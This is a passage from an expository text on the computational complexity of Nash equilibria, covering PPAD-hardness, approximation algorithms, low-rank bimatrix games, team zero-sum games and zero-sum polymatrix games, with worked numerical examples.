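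A program can easily compute its guarantee from its own payoffs alone, but the guarantee leaves out whatever the players could gain by coordinating. The two-line game also has equilibria in which the programs use different lines and get 90 and 72, both well above 60, just as two stag hunters can get 4 instead of the 2 that hunting hares guarantees. Eilon (1973) observes in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle* that players need restraint and co-operation to do better than maximin. A program that follows the maximin strategy averages 60 even when it can see that the other has taken the slow line and that the fast line would give it 90.

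## Why general-sum equilibria rarely have a formula

Players who want more than their maximin guarantee usually have to work out an equilibrium, and for most games no formula gives one. "No closed form" can mean three things here. There may be no explicit formula that turns any table of payoffs into an answer. There may be no exact finite expression, because the equilibrium probabilities can't be written as fractions, or even with roots. Or there may be no efficient algorithm, so that computing time grows very rapidly with the size of the game.

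The expression (d − c)/D solves a two-by-two zero-sum game without a saddle point, but no single formula covers larger games because the answer depends on which actions the players use. Linear programming still solves any two-player zero-sum game quickly, and if the payoffs are whole numbers, it can always return exact fractions. Two-player general-sum games with whole-number payoffs also have equilibria in exact fractions, but there is probably no efficient algorithm for finding one. With three players, every equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, even when the payoffs are whole numbers.

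### Two players

A two-by-two game with no pure-strategy equilibrium still has a formula for its mixed equilibrium. Row's probability is the zero-sum expression (d − c)/D with Column's payoffs in place of Row's. Column's probabilities come from the matching expression in Row's payoffs.

In larger games, a solver could easily find an equilibrium if it were given the actions each player uses in it. Setting a player's payoffs equal across those actions gives linear equations for the other player's probabilities. The solver would then check that the probabilities are positive and that no unused action has a higher payoff.

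The two-by-three game in which mutual maximin beat the equilibrium shows how such guesses fail. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column's average payoff is

from Left: 3 − 2p
from Middle: 3 − 3p
from Right: 4 − 4p.

Suppose that Row mixes and Column uses Left and Middle. These give Column equal payoffs only at p = 0, where Row isn't mixing, so the guess is wrong. Middle and Right fail in the same way because their payoffs are equal only at p = 1, and no value of p makes all three payoffs equal. Left and Right each give Column 2 at p = 1/2, where Middle gives 1.5, and guessing that Column uses these two leads to the equilibrium.

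A player with n actions could use any of 2^n − 1 sets of them, so two such players have (2^n − 1)² possible combinations. With 10 actions each, that is about a million, which a computer can check in moments. With 50 each, it is more than 10^30. An equilibrium is still simple to write down, because linear equations with whole-number coefficients have fractions as solutions.

### Three players

With three players, a player's expected payoff depends on two other people's independent choices, so the equations multiply their probabilities together. Suppose three people sit in a circle and each chooses heads or tails. A player scores 1 by choosing the opposite side from their left neighbour. The score rises to 2 if the player did this with heads and the right neighbour also chose heads. If the left neighbour chooses heads with probability l and the right neighbour with probability r, the player's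 average score is

from heads: (1 − l)(1 + r)
from tails: l.

No player can stick to one side in equilibrium. If one player always chose heads, the person to their right would always choose tails, and the next person to the right would always choose heads. The first player would then do better with tails. The same argument rules out always choosing tails. So all three players mix, and each player's two averages must be equal:

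l = (1 + r)/(2 + r).

There is one such equation for each player. Changing r changes l by at most a quarter as much, so only one value can return to itself after a full trip around the circle. All three players therefore choose heads with the same probability p, where

p² + p − 1 = 0, so p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

Every payoff in this game is 0, 1 or 2, but its only equilibrium probability is irrational. Nash's 1951 paper gives a similar example, a simplified three-player poker game whose only equilibrium involves the square root of 321.

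Equilibria can involve numbers more complicated than square roots. Datta proved that the real solutions of any system of polynomial equations correspond to the fully mixed equilibria of some three-player game. Polynomials of degree five or higher often have solutions that cannot be written using only arithmetic and roots. For every number of players from four upwards, Orzech and Rinard found games with a single equilibrium and payoffs of only 0, 1 and 2. None of the probabilities in these equilibria can be written using only arithmetic and roots.

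A computer can still approximate such numbers, but strategies can be nearly stable without being near an equilibrium. Suppose that Bottom always gives Row 0.001 less than Top. A Row who plays Bottom can gain only 0.001 by switching, yet Row plays Top in every exact equilibrium. *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (2026) notes that finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is FIXP-complete, which means it is as hard as finding an exact fixed point of any function built from basic arithmetic and the maximum and minimum operations.

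### Existence without a method

Nash's existence proof applies Brouwer's theorem to a rule that shifts probability towards actions with higher payoffs. Any strategies that the rule leaves unchanged form an equilibrium, but applying the rule repeatedly may not lead to one.

This can fail even in a tiny zero-sum game such as matching pennies, where each player shows one side of a coin. Row wins 1 from Column if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ, and the only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. Suppose Row starts by showing heads 51% of the time and Column 50%. After two applications of the rule, Row is back at 50%, but Column is at about 48%, nearly twice as far from the equilibrium as Row was at the start. As the rule is repeated, the strategies circle the equilibrium and move away from it.

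One proof of Brouwer's theorem contains a search. It represents the strategies as points in a large triangle, cuts that triangle into many small ones, and labels each corner 1, 2 or 3 according to the direction in which the rule moves it. If the corners of a small triangle have all three labels, the rule moves them in conflicting directions. It can therefore barely move them, so an approximate fixed point lies there.

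The search for a small triangle with all three labels treats every side whose ends are labelled 1 and 2 as a door. A small triangle with a door either has all three labels or has exactly two doors. A search that enters from outside therefore never has a choice of route and never revisits a triangle. The outer edge has an odd number of doors, so at least one entrance leads to a triangle with all three labels. The search always works, but the number of small triangles grows exponentially with the number of actions, and the route may pass through a large share of them.

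### The end of a line

In 1994 the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou turned this kind of search into a general problem called End-of-Line. There are 2^n rooms, each named by n binary digits. Every room has at most one previous room and at most one next room, and two short programs calculate the names of those rooms. One room has a next room but no previous one, so it starts a line. The task is to find another room where a line starts or stops. One must exist because the line from the first room has to stop somewhere. But with 100-digit names, following that line at a billion rooms a second could take 40 trillion years, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

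*On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) defines PPAD as the class of search problems that always have a solution and that a fast procedure can translate into End-of-Line. The better-known class NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and it fits Nash equilibrium poorly because the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes.

Papadimitriou conjectured that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is in PPAD and at least as hard as every other problem in the class. More than a decade later, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this for games with four players, and Chen and Deng then proved it for two (Roughgarden 2018, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*).

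The proofs start with an arbitrary End-of-Line problem and build a game in which every equilibrium simulates the problem's two programs, one logic gate at a time. The players' probabilities represent the signals. To copy a signal, for instance, the game needs a player W whose probability w of choosing "yes" equals another player's probability u. A helper receives u for choosing "yes" and w for choosing "no", and W is paid for matching the helper. If w were larger than u, the helper would choose "no" and W would match it, making w zero. If w were smaller than u, both would choose "yes", making w equal to 1. Each case contradicts its assumption, so w = u in every equilibrium. In the two-player version, the same two players handle all the signals, with a separate group of actions for each signal.

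A fast algorithm for every two-player game would therefore solve every problem in PPAD, including finding approximate Brouwer fixed points. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, also ruled out a fully polynomial approximation scheme unless all of PPAD is easy. Such a scheme would find an equilibrium to within any error ε in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε. The same hardness holds for zero-sum games between two teams of two players, as Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) show in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*.

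### The Lemke–Howson algorithm

The best-known exact method for two-player games, which Lemke and Howson published in 1964, also follows a line. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action is either unused or a best response. The algorithm exempts one action from this condition and moves through pairs of strategies that satisfy it for all the others. In the parking game, suppose the exempt action is legal parking. The driver starts by always parking legally, so the inspector's best response is never to check. The algorithm then raises the rate of illegal parking to 20%, where the inspector becomes willing to check. Next it raises the rate of checking to 10%, where legal parking becomes a best response again. Every action now satisfies the condition, so this is the equilibrium.

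*Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) explains that in games without ties, the pairs the algorithm can visit form separate paths and closed loops. Each path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even. One end is an artificial starting point where nobody plays anything, and the rest are equilibria, so the number of equilibria is odd. The stag hunt and the battle of the sexes each have three. The paths also place the two-player problem in PPAD. The algorithm is often quick in practice, but Savani and von Stengel constructed games in 2006 for which the path is exponentially long.

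### Typical games

PPAD-completeness concerns the hardest games of each size, so it implies little about any particular game. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta studied games whose payoffs are drawn independently from a normal or uniform distribution. As the number of actions per player, n, grows, the probability that some equilibrium uses only two actions for each player approaches 1, and a simple search finds it in little more than n³ steps.

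However, this chance approaches 1 slowly. When the search fails, the solver must fall back on a method such as Lemke–Howson, whose running time can grow exponentially, and these rare cases could dominate the average. In *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025), Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues solve this problem for games whose payoffs are all 0 or 1, proving that the average running time is polynomial for almost every frequency of 1s.

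Real games aren't random tables, and finding a Nash equilibrium can stay hard even under simple restrictions on the payoffs. The problem remains PPAD-complete when every payoff is 0 or 1. Goldberg's *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) reports that it also remains hard when each row and column has at most ten non-zero entries. Boodaghians, Brakensiek, Hopkins and Rubinstein proved that a hard game can stay hard after noise of a fixed size is added to its payoffs, although a game with entirely random payoffs is usually easy.

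Listing all the equilibria is harder, even for random games. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (2026) notes that the average number of equilibria grows exponentially with the size of the table.

### How close a fast algorithm can get

In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies, with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is a weak requirement when ε is large. In Starr's prisoner's dilemma, payoffs run from −10 to −1, a range of nine years, and a prisoner who breaks a mutual silence gains one year. Mutual silence is therefore an approximate equilibrium with ε = 1/9, or about 0.11, although it is not an exact equilibrium.

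Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game has approximate equilibria that are simple to describe. Suppose each player samples actions from their exact equilibrium strategy and then plays the sampled actions with equal probability. If each player has n actions, roughly log n/ε² samples are enough to keep the payoff of every action the opponent might choose within about ε of its original value. Some pair of short lists is therefore an approximate equilibrium, and a computer can find one without knowing the exact equilibrium by trying all pairs of short lists. This takes about n^(log n/ε²) steps, which is quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only as fast as log n.

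Rubinstein proved in 2016 that for some fixed ε this is nearly the best possible. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) gives the lower bound as n^((log n)^(1 − o(1))), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The bound depends on the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, the assumption that solving End-of-Line takes exponential time.

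Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to extend the lower bound to errors that shrink as the game grows. The extension depends on a second conjecture, PCP for PPAD, for which OpenAI published a proof in September 2026.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted a related hypothesis, the original exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses each contain three terms (3-SAT). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables, n. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new exponent is proportional to n log log n/√(log n), which is only slightly smaller than n. The hypothesis for PPAD already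 allows for speedups of this size, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. Rubinstein's conclusion therefore still stands.

Rubinstein's result leaves room for polynomial-time algorithms with larger errors. One from 2006, by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, guarantees an error of at most 1/2 in three steps:

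1. Choose any action i for Row.
2. Let Column play j, a best response to i.
3. Find k, Row's best response to j, and let Row play i and k with equal probability.

Row plays a best response half the time, so Row can gain at most 1/2 by switching. Column plays a best response to the action Row plays half the time, so Column can also gain at most 1/2.

By 2008 Tsaknakis and Spirakis had reduced the error to about 0.339. Their method adjusts both strategies in small steps to lower the larger of the two players' possible gains. When no small step helps, it combines the resulting strategies with others to reduce the error further. Reducing the error to 1/3 took another fifteen years. In October 2026, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, by Li and Li, reduced it to about 0.3095, the best guarantee so far for two-player games in general. OpenAI's Codex proposed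 and refined the candidate algorithms and developed the proof.

Jaillet and Farina reached an error of about 0.293 for symmetric games, in which the players have the same actions and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs. Their algorithm approximates an equilibrium and does all its optimizing by solving zero-sum games. In the first of these, one player picks two actions i and j, the other picks k, and the first wins A(i, k) − A(k, j) from the second. Suppose the second player has a mixed strategy x that keeps the first player's average winnings to at most v. The best response to x then earns at most v more than the lowest payoff x could receive, and so at most v more than x earns against itself. If v is small, both players can use x. If v is large, the algorithm takes a strategy from the first player's solution and improves it by solving more zero-sum games. Thirteen rounds are enough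 for an error of 0.3.

Polynomial-time guarantees get worse with more players. The classical guarantee for m players is an error of 1 − 1/m, which Li, Li and Deng have lowered to about 1/2 for three players. Deng and colleagues prove that for every fixed error below 1, there is a number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that error if the hypothesis for PPAD holds. They found the proof with help from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Any strategies have an error of at most 1, so under this hypothesis a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee almost nothing for games with many players.

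### How far a game can be from zero-sum

One way to measure a game's distance from zero-sum is the rank of the table A + B, which is the smallest number of tables of the form a(i)b(j) that add up to it. A zero-sum game has rank 0. Suppose a seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer chooses how many units to take. The payment between them cancels out in A + B, so if the total benefit is the benefit per unit times the number of units, the game has rank 1.

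Adsul, Garg and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games*, explain why the rank matters. Add up what the two players could gain by switching to their best responses:

(Row's best payoff against y) + (Column's best payoff against x) − Σ x(i) y(j) [A(i, j) + B(i, j)].

This total is never negative, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium, so solving the game means minimizing it. Linear programming can handle the first two terms, but the last term multiplies the players' probabilities together, which couples their problems, as happens in games played over time. If A + B is zero, the last term vanishes and each player has a separate linear program. If A + B has rank 1, the term is the product of two averages.

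Adsul and colleagues use this to find an equilibrium in polynomial time. Suppose that in the running zero-sum game, Column also gets a bonus for playing Left, worth 1 if Row plays Top and 2 if Row plays Bottom. If we replace this bonus with a fixed amount λ, the new game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, because subtracting λ from Row's payoff whenever Column plays Left makes the game zero-sum without changing Row's incentives. In the solution, Row plays Top with probability (3 + λ)/7.

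The guess λ is right if it equals the average bonus that Row's strategy produces. For λ = 1, Row plays Top with probability 4/7 and the average bonus is 10/7, so the guess is too low. For λ = 2, the average is 9/7, so the guess is too high. Repeatedly halving the interval leads to λ = 11/8, where Row plays Top with probability 5/8, and this is the equilibrium of the original game. The same search works for large tables by solving a linear program at each step.

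A game of rank 2 would need two such amounts, and Adsul and colleagues give an example in which the halving method fails. Mehta (2014) proved in *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard* that the problem is hard for rank 3 and above, and Chen and Paparas have since claimed the same for rank 2. These hardness results apply only to exact solutions. For any fixed rank, an algorithm by Kannan and Theobald finds approximate equilibria in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε. Such an algorithm probably doesn't exist for two-player games in general.

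A game's rank can overstate its difficulty. The button game has rank 2, yet it has the same equilibrium as a zero-sum game. An analyst should therefore check whether a game can be converted to a zero-sum game with the same equilibria before concluding that it is hard.

Adsul and colleagues show that games of rank 1 can also have exponentially many equilibria. A computer can find one of them quickly, but the players still wouldn't know which one to expect.

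## Zero-sum games with many players or teams

When payoffs add up to zero, two players are opponents, but three or more players can have reasons to cooperate. In the board game Diplomacy, for example, seven players compete for a fixed total score and still need allies. Minimax therefore requires a zero-sum game with exactly two sides, each acting as one player. Without two such sides, the zero-sum condition may place no real restriction on the game.

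### The passive extra player

Any general-sum game becomes zero-sum if we add a player who makes no choices and receives the negative of the other players' total payoff. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used this construction in 1944 to extend their theory of zero-sum games to general-sum games. The table below shows the stag hunt with such a player, a bank, whose payoff comes third in each cell.

| Stag hunt with a bank | Stag | Hare |
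|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4, −8 | 0, 3, −3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0, −3 | 2, 2, −4 |

Adding the bank does not change the hunters' options or incentives, so the game has the same three equilibria as before, in which the bank gets −8, −16/3 or −4. Equilibria of a three-player zero-sum game can therefore have different payoffs, and combining strategies from different equilibria may not produce an equilibrium. The two-player zero-sum condition, B = −A, ties one player's payoffs to the other's, but with the bank the condition becomes C = −A − B, which determines C and leaves A and B free.

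The bank's payoff must offset the other players' total without changing their payoffs. ProofWiki's *Non-Zero-Sum Game as Zero-Sum Game* instead describes an extra player who takes any surplus from one of the existing players. Such a payment doesn't change the total, so it can't make the game zero-sum, and it changes the payer's incentives.

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Any N-person Game Whether Zero-sum or Not* (2016), recommended adding a player to make a general-sum game zero-sum, because zero-sum games are easier to treat from a unified point of view. The extra player does not make the game easier to solve, however. Anyone with a fast algorithm for three-player zero-sum games could solve a two-player general-sum game by adding a bank that balances the payoffs, running the algorithm and ignoring the bank's payoffs. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*,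 by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, points out that three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard as two-player general-sum games, which probably have no efficient algorithm.

Minimax does apply if the three players form two united sides. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked what each possible alliance could secure if everyone else joined forces against it. In the stag hunt with a bank, the two hunters can secure 8 between them, and Row alone can secure 2. These numbers don't determine which alliance will form or how its members will share the proceeds.

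### Teammates who can't share a coin

Minimax solutions also fail to carry over when the alliances are fixed in advance. In a team zero-sum game, all members of one team receive the same payoff, and all members of the other receive its negative.

Suppose two teammates each choose heads or tails without communicating, and an opponent guesses which side they chose. The team gets 1 if both teammates choose the same side and the opponent guesses the other, and 0 otherwise. The opponent loses whatever the team wins. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, works through the same game with the opponent's guess relabelled, so the team wins when all three coins match.

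If the teammates choose heads with probabilities x and y, independently of each other, the team's chance of winning is

if the opponent guesses tails: xy
if the opponent guesses heads: (1 − x)(1 − y).

The product of these two chances is x(1 − x) × y(1 − y), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller chance can't exceed 1/4. The teammates secure exactly 1/4 if each tosses a fair coin.

Now consider how far the opponent can hold the team down. If the opponent guesses heads with probability z, the teammates win with probability z by both choosing tails and 1 − z by both choosing heads. One of these is at least 1/2. By guessing at random, the opponent holds the team to exactly 1/2, because the team can win only when its coins match, and then only half the time. So

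max over x and y of min over z = 1/4, but min over z of max over x and y = 1/2.

The teammates can close the gap by flipping a coin that both of them see and the opponent doesn't. If both choose the side it lands on, they win half the time, no matter what the opponent guesses.

| Chance of each result | Both heads | Both tails | Different sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate coins** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
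| **Shared coin** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Each teammate shows heads half the time in both rows. The shared coin helps only because it eliminates the mismatches.

The proof by linear programming fails here even though the opponent's payoff is the negative of the team's. A single player in the team's place could mix the four actions, one for each pair of sides, in any proportions. Teammates who choose independently, playing heads with probabilities x and y, can produce only mixtures in which the chance of two heads is xy. They can always play two heads or always play two tails, but they can't produce an even mixture of the two without a shared coin. A linear program requires every average of permitted strategies to be permitted. Written in terms of x and y, the team's constraints contain the product xy, so they are not linear.

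Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, describe a perfectly coordinated team as a single "virtual" player. Replacing a real team with a virtual player is harmless only if the team's members can carry out the coordinated plan. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes the same point about teams without opponents. Treating the team as one planner preserves the best attainable payoff but does not specify which of several equally good plans each member will follow.

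Teammates can share a coin without talking during the game. Farina imagines them writing complete plans for both players, sealing the plans in envelopes and drawing one just before play. They could also feed the time on a common clock into a random number generator. The draw must stay secret, since an opponent who saw the shared coin would win every time. Sometimes teammates can't share a coin at all, and *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) gives the examples of rules that forbid communication and security concerns that make it impractical. Schulman and Vazirani mention a model of evolution in which a species is a team, its genes are the players, and the frequencies of the variants of different genes are independent.

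The shared coin also relies on the teammates having identical payoffs. Suppose one of them earns a private bonus of 0.6 for choosing heads. When the coin lands tails, following it earns that teammate 0.5 on average against an opponent who guesses at random, while choosing heads earns 0.6. The teammate will always choose heads, so the opponent can guess heads every time and never lose. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025) shows that an equilibrium computed as if teammates had identical payoffs can be unstable, and proposes a solution in which teammates correlate their actions but have individual payoffs.

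### Team maxmin equilibrium

If teammates have to randomize independently, they can still look for the best guarantee available to them. Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the solution for a team facing one opponent. The teammates choose

the x and y that maximise min over z of A(x, y, z),

where A is the team's payoff. Together with a suitable strategy for the opponent, these form a team maxmin equilibrium. In the coin game, all three players toss fair coins and the team gets 1/4.

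A team maxmin equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the teammates' strategies x and y maximize the team's worst-case payoff. Some of the opponent's actions hold the team to that worst case. If every mixture of these actions left at least one teammate with a profitable small change, some small joint change in x and y would raise the team's payoff against all of these actions at once. The worst case would then improve, which contradicts the choice of x and y. So the opponent has a mixture of these actions against which neither teammate can gain by a small change. Neither can gain by a large change either, because the team's payoff is linear in each teammate's own strategy. The opponent also can't gain by deviating, because the mixture uses only actions that minimize the team's payoff.

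No Nash equilibrium is better for the team than the one in which it plays its maxmin strategies. In any equilibrium the opponent plays a best response, so the team gets the worst case for the strategies it uses, and the maxmin strategies have the highest worst case. Other equilibria can be much worse. In the coin game, it is also an equilibrium for both teammates to choose heads and the opponent to guess heads. The team gets 0, and a teammate can't improve on that by switching alone, because the teammates' choices would no longer match. The same holds for tails. The equilibria therefore give the team 1/4, 0 and 0, so payoffs aren't unique. Strategies aren't interchangeable either, because combining the team's heads from one equilibrium with the opponent's tails from another doesn't produce an equilibrium.

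Farina advises caution with the word "equilibrium" here because the minimax theorem doesn't hold. When two teammates and their opponent all toss fair coins, neither teammate can gain by changing strategy alone, but if both switched to heads, they would win half the time. Nash's definition checks only one player's deviations at a time, which is enough in a two-player game because each side has only one player.

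Except in degenerate games, there is only one team maxmin equilibrium, according to *Team-Maxmin Equilibrium*, a 2017 paper on teams that can't correlate their strategies. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, proves that the solution also exists in some games with infinitely many strategies. It can be awkward to write down, though. Suppose the team wins 2 instead of 1 when both teammates choose tails and the opponent guesses heads. The teammates' best guarantee then comes from equalizing xy and 2(1 − x)(1 − y) with x = y, which gives

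x = 2 − √2, or about 0.586,

and a guaranteed payoff of about 0.343. With a shared coin, they would both choose heads two-thirds of the time and guarantee 2/3. Irrational numbers can therefore appear even when the payoffs are 0, 1 and 2 and the goals of the two sides are exactly opposed. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, go further and construct a game of two against one whose only Nash equilibrium is irrational.

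### The cost of acting independently

When both sides are teams, each is hurt by its own lack of coordination. Schulman and Vazirani measure this harm by comparing what a team gets when it commits to its strategies before the other team with what it gets when it commits after. These amounts are equal in a two-player zero-sum game.

In their example, each player chooses heads or tails. If both teams are unanimous, they play matching pennies as if each were one player. If only one team is unanimous, it wins, and if neither is, the game is a tie. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Suppose each team has two members and the team that wants to match commits first. Its members can do no better than each toss a separate fair coin. The other team then picks a side unanimously, and the first team wins only if both its coins land on that side, which has probability 1/4. The first team therefore averages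 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. If it committed second, it could average 1/2. If the members of each team could share a coin toss, both teams would average 0 in either order.

For teams of k players, the difference between committing second and committing first is

2(1 − 2^(1 − k)),

which is 0 for single players, 1 for pairs and 1.5 for teams of three. Schulman and Vazirani prove that no game with two actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1 has a larger gap. As the teams grow, it approaches 2, the difference between certain defeat and certain victory. Large teams that can't coordinate can therefore be in a game where almost everything depends on who commits last, even though the payoffs are as opposed as they are in chess.

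### The difficulty of computing team equilibria

Finding the team's best equilibrium is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every yes-or-no problem whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. Finding any Nash equilibrium is easier, and how much easier depends on the sizes of the two sides. Anagnostides and colleagues settled the last open case in 2026.

| Players on each side | Finding a Nash equilibrium | Time to get within ε |
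|---|---|---|
| **One against one** | Polynomial time | Polynomial, even for an exact answer |
| **Two or more against one** | CLS-complete | Polynomial in the game's size and 1/ε |
| **Two or more against two or more** | PPAD-complete | No such algorithm unless all of PPAD is easy |

*The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024) describes CLS (continuous local search) as a class of problems for which both a fixed-point argument and a local-search argument guarantee a solution. A local search takes small steps that each improve some number, and stops when no such step remains. CLS lies inside PPAD, so its problems are no harder than the hardest problems in PPAD, and probably easier.

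A team facing one opponent can search for an equilibrium by improving its own worst-case payoff. The proof that a team maxmin equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium uses only the fact that no small change in the team's strategies raises this payoff. The same argument therefore applies wherever the search gets stuck, even if the worst-case payoff is higher elsewhere, and some opponent strategy forms a Nash equilibrium with the team's strategies at that point.

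If the opponent is also a team, this last step fails. Deterring both teammates now requires a mixture over pairs of actions, one for each opponent, and two opponents who must randomize independently may be unable to produce it. The 2024 paper covers an exception, in which the payoffs come from interactions between pairs of players and the opponents don't interact with one another. In that case only each opponent's own probabilities matter, and the problem is again CLS-complete.

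*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) showed that computing a Nash equilibrium is in CLS when a team faces a single opponent, but left the two-against-two case open. The difficulty of that case was not obvious, because the hardness proofs for general-sum games don't carry over. Those proofs copy signals by rewarding a player for matching a helper whose own payoff is unrelated to that player's, whereas every player's payoff in a team game is either one team's payoff or its negative.

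Anagnostides and colleagues use the opposing team to make two teammates choose an action with almost equal probabilities, x and x′. In the proof, an opponent can bet on the difference, winning x − x′ or x′ − x from the team, or abstain. If the probabilities differ, the opponent bets on the larger, and a teammate can stop the loss by moving to the other's probability. With high enough stakes, x and x′ are almost equal in every equilibrium. The 2025 paper used a similar device to show that finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete even with two players against one.

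Copies are useful because an expected payoff multiplies the probabilities of different players, so it can't contain x². With a copy, xx′ does the same job. The 2026 proof builds a circuit in which each wire has a strategy x from one team and a strategy y from the other. The wire is on if x and y are far apart and off if they are close. The payoff measures their squared distance as

(x − y)(x′ − y′) = xx′ − xy′ − yx′ + yy′.

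The terms xx′ and yy′ each multiply two teammates' probabilities, so this measurement requires two players on each team. A game with one player on each team has only terms like xy, which linear programming can handle.

The distances on each gate's input wires determine whether a contest between x and y is switched on at its output wire. While the contest is off, x and y stay close together, but switching it on moves them apart unless they solve another PPAD-hard problem built into it. Every equilibrium therefore contains either a consistent setting of the whole circuit or a solution to the built-in problem, and finding either is as hard as any problem in PPAD. The remaining steps replace products of three probabilities with straight-line approximations and merge the many players into two per team.

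The proof covers errors that shrink as the game grows. It is still open whether a fast algorithm could reach some small fixed error in team games with a constant number of players. Rubinstein's lower bound makes such an algorithm unlikely for general-sum games.

### Zero-sum games made of pairs

A zero-sum game with many players isn't always hard to solve. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a two-player game with each of their neighbours in a network, and must use the same action in all of them. A player's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs from these games. Cai and colleagues study polymatrix games in which all the players' total payoffs sum to zero.

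They find an equilibrium with one linear program, which chooses a mixed strategy for each player, all of them together written y, and a number w(i) for each player i:

minimize w(1) + w(2) + … + w(n) subject to w(i) ≥ P(i, s, y) for every player i and action s,

where P(i, s, y) is the average payoff that player i would get from action s against the others' strategies. The constraints are linear because this payoff is a sum over neighbours, with one neighbour's probabilities in each term. In the three-player game of heads and tails from the previous section, by contrast, a player's payoff from heads was (1 − l)(1 + r), which multiplies the probabilities of both neighbours.

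The lowest permitted w(i) is what player i could get from a best response. The current payoffs add up to zero, so the sum of these numbers is also the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response. As in two-player games, that total is never negative and is zero exactly at an equilibrium. An equilibrium exists by Nash's theorem, so the minimum is zero and the program's solutions are exactly the equilibria. Cai and colleagues also prove this without Nash's theorem, using the dual program. With two players, the program adds together the two programs that solve an ordinary zero-sum game.

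Their example of a three-player game shows what else survives. Ann always shows heads. Bob and Cat can each show heads or tails. Ann wins 1 from Bob if their coins match and pays Bob 1 if they don't. Bob wins 1 from Cat if their coins match and pays Cat 1 if they don't. Let t be the probability that Bob shows tails and h the probability that Cat shows heads. The lowest permitted values of w are

for Ann: 1 − 2t
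for Bob: 2 − 2h
for Cat: the larger of 2t − 1 and 1 − 2t.

The sum of Ann's and Cat's numbers is zero if t is at least 1/2 and positive otherwise, and Bob's number is zero only if h = 1. The equilibria are therefore all the cases in which Cat always shows heads and Bob shows tails at least half the time. In these equilibria, the payoffs to Ann, Bob and Cat are (−1, 0, 1) if Bob always shows tails and (0, 0, 0) if he tosses a fair coin.

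So the players don't have unique equilibrium payoffs. Bob is indifferent in every equilibrium, because whatever Bob wins from Ann goes to Cat, but Bob's choice affects Ann's and Cat's payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who is indifferent between two actions can't affect the opponent's payoff by choosing between them, since the opponent's payoff is always the negative of the player's own.

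Equilibrium strategies need not be maximin strategies either. Cat's maximin strategy is to toss a fair coin, which guarantees an average payoff of 0. In every equilibrium, however, Cat always shows heads, which guarantees only −1. If Cat tossed a coin instead, Bob would average 0 in the game with Cat whatever he showed, so he would show tails to beat Ann. Cat would then do better by showing heads.

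In this game the equilibrium strategies can still be combined freely, but not if Ann may also choose a side and plays a third game with Cat, in which Cat wins 1 from Ann if their coins match and pays Ann 1 if they don't. It is then an equilibrium for all three to show heads, and another for all three to show tails. It is not an equilibrium for Ann to show tails while the others show heads, because Cat loses both games and could win both by switching to tails.

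The fourth property of two-player zero-sum games still holds. If the players follow a coarse correlated equilibrium, their average behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. A player who commits to an action in advance may face neighbours whose advice is correlated, but the player's payoff is a sum over neighbours, so it depends only on how often each neighbour takes each action. Setting w(i) to player i's payoff from following the advice therefore satisfies every constraint of the program. These payoffs add up to zero, so the average strategies are an optimal solution and hence an equilibrium. In the coin game for two teammates, by contrast, coordination raises the team's payoff from 1/4 to 1/2 because that payoff depends on both teammates' choices at once.

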